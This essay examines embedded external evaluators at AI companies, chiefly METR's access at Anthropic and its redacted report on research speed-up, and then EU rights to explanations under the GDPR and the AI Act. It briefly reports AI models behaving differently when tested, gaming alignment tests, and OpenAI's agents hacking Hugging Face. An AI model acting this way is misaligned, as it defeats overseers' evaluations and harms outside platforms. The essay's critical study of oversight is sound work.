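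In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. The company says it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

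OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Nearly what the company's own risk assessors see | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each organisation |
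| Who decides whether to publish | METR | Each organisation, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information |

The case for putting evaluators inside AI companies is that testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before release. The danger may also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in promoting embedded evaluation, since it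 was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

METR's first major report after the October announcement shows how much redaction can remove. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

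METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

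Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that much of the best evidence is missing, but they can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

The access did reveal something that readers could not have found themselves. In August Anthropic had publicly stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

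The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. O'Neill's point about transparency applies here, since a statement can be public and defensible and still leave readers with the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

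### Objections to the current arrangements

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, too few to keep track of a company with thousands. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

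Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic described the terms of access. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that these ties do not prevent criticism. But it doesn't answer the objection about power, because an evaluator who can lose access may hesitate over a finding that would seriously damage the company, and outsiders would never know. METR has made modest claims for itself in the past, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

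Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a fully independent evaluator of AI risk would lack the kind of established standards that financial auditors use to check accounts. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about this that an auditor could verify. A model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. Outside evaluators therefore have to use their own judgement, and Cotra thinks the evidence should be public so that other researchers can challenge that judgement and develop better standards.

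Anthropic has some reason to keep the evidence secret, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risks that METR was assessing. But it could still let several independent groups, rather than METR alone, examine the evidence confidentially. If they published their disagreements, the public would have a check on each group's judgement.

### What EU law gives users and affected people

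A regulator can get access without the company's consent. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers under the European Union's AI Act. EU law also gives some rights directly to people affected by automated decisions, and entitles deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, to information.

The older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can contest the decision and demand that a person step in. Applicants are also entitled to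 "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of a particular decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that it did, in a case about a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Such customers can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. A counterfactual explanation, showing how different personal data would have changed the result, may be enough. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or data protection authority, which inspects them on the customer's behalf and decides how much the customer may see.

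The AI Act adds duties, mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone many of these duties from August 2026.

| Rule | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, articles 15 and 22 | Information about the logic of fully automated decisions, and safeguards against them | Applies |
| AI Act, article 50 | Notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Applies since August 2026 |
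| AI Act, article 13 | Information that lets deployers interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately, including its accuracy and limits | Postponed to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, article 26 | Notice to people that a deployer is using a system from the high-risk list in decisions about them | Postponed to December 2027 |
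| AI Act, article 86 | An explanation, on request, of a harmful decision based on such a system | Not itself postponed, but dependent on rules that are |

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a person made with an AI system's help, which often fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. But it covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. It also excludes systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so a patient whose doctor relied on AI software classed as a medical device may have no claim under it.

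Neither law mentions faithfulness in the technical sense. The closest wording is "actually applied" in the court's ruling, which in principle rules out plausible but invented reasons, because they would not describe the procedure the company used. But the court set no test for detecting invented reasons, and customers would struggle to detect them on their own. Under the bank's "A or B" rule, for example, if the bank wrongly told an applicant that clearing the debt would have secured the loan, the applicant could discover the error only by clearing the debt and applying again.

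Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. An employer could probably comply by truthfully telling an applicant that their score was in the bottom tenth and that a manager rejected everyone in that group. The applicant would then know how the employer used the score, but not why the model produced it.
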